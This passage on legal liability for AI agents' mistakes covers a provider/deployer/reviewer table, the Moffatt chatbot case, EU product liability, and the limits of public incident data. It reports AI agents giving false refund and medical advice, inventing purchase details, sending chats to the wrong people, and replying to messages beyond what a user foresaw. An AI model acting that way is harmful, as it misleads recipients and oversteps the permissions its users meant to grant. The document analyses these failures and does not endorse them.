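| Provider | The model, the records it retrieves, the default settings | Its contract with the deployer, or product liability for injuries | The recipient usually has no contract with it and can't inspect the system |
| Deployer | The choice of tool, staffing, testing, the limits on an agent | Negligence, as in *Moffatt*, or its contract with the customer | Proving a lack of reasonable care, often over a small sum |
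| Reviewer | The final text | Professional negligence, a licensing board, or discipline at work | The log may not show what she saw or how long she had |

The deployer is usually the easiest party for the recipient to pursue, since its name is on the message. *Moffatt* does not mention who supplied the chatbot. A deployer that pays may try to recover the money from the provider, but a contract written by the provider may limit this.

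An AI provider is easier to hold liable when its tool causes physical injury. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require the injured person to prove negligence. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a customer who lost only the price of an air ticket couldn't claim under it. If the ibuprofen reply led to serious bleeding, the patient could in principle claim against the provider for a defective tool, and against the clinic or doctor for careless review.

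Private users of agents have no employer to share the responsibility. Robb chose the settings and would also have been the reviewer if Muse had requested approval. A court might expect him to understand a setting he switched on. It might equally ask why Meta let permission to answer messages extend to his address, since few users can foresee everything a general permission will cover.

### What the cases leave out

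Failures become public only when a recipient notices the error, keeps the evidence and finds someone who takes the complaint seriously. Moffatt, for example, had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A customer who believes a false refund rule never complains, and many who notice the error won't pursue a claim for a few hundred dollars.

The number of known cases is therefore a poor measure of how often systems fail. Suppose one company's agent sends 1,000 seriously wrong messages a year and 0.1% of them become public, while another's sends 100 and 1% become public. Each company would have one known case, although the first made ten times as many errors. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal Meta posts about Muse supplying made-up information about purchases and sending users chats that seemed meant for other people. People had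 downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by then. The posts show that the faults occurred, but dividing their number by the downloads would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many users had a problem and didn't report it.

Case collections have the same limits because they draw largely on the press. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) is an AI-generated summary based on a news article. It refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", but The Information described an in-house tool similar to the publicly available agent OpenClaw. Anyone who counted such entries without reading the original reports would include mistakes like this one in their data.

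Errors that reviewers catch are even less visible. A doctor who deletes "you can take ibuprofen" from an AI-drafted reply before sending it leaves at most a small edit in a log. Two clinics could each receive ten complaints about faulty replies, even if doctors at one had caught 90 others and doctors at the other had caught none.
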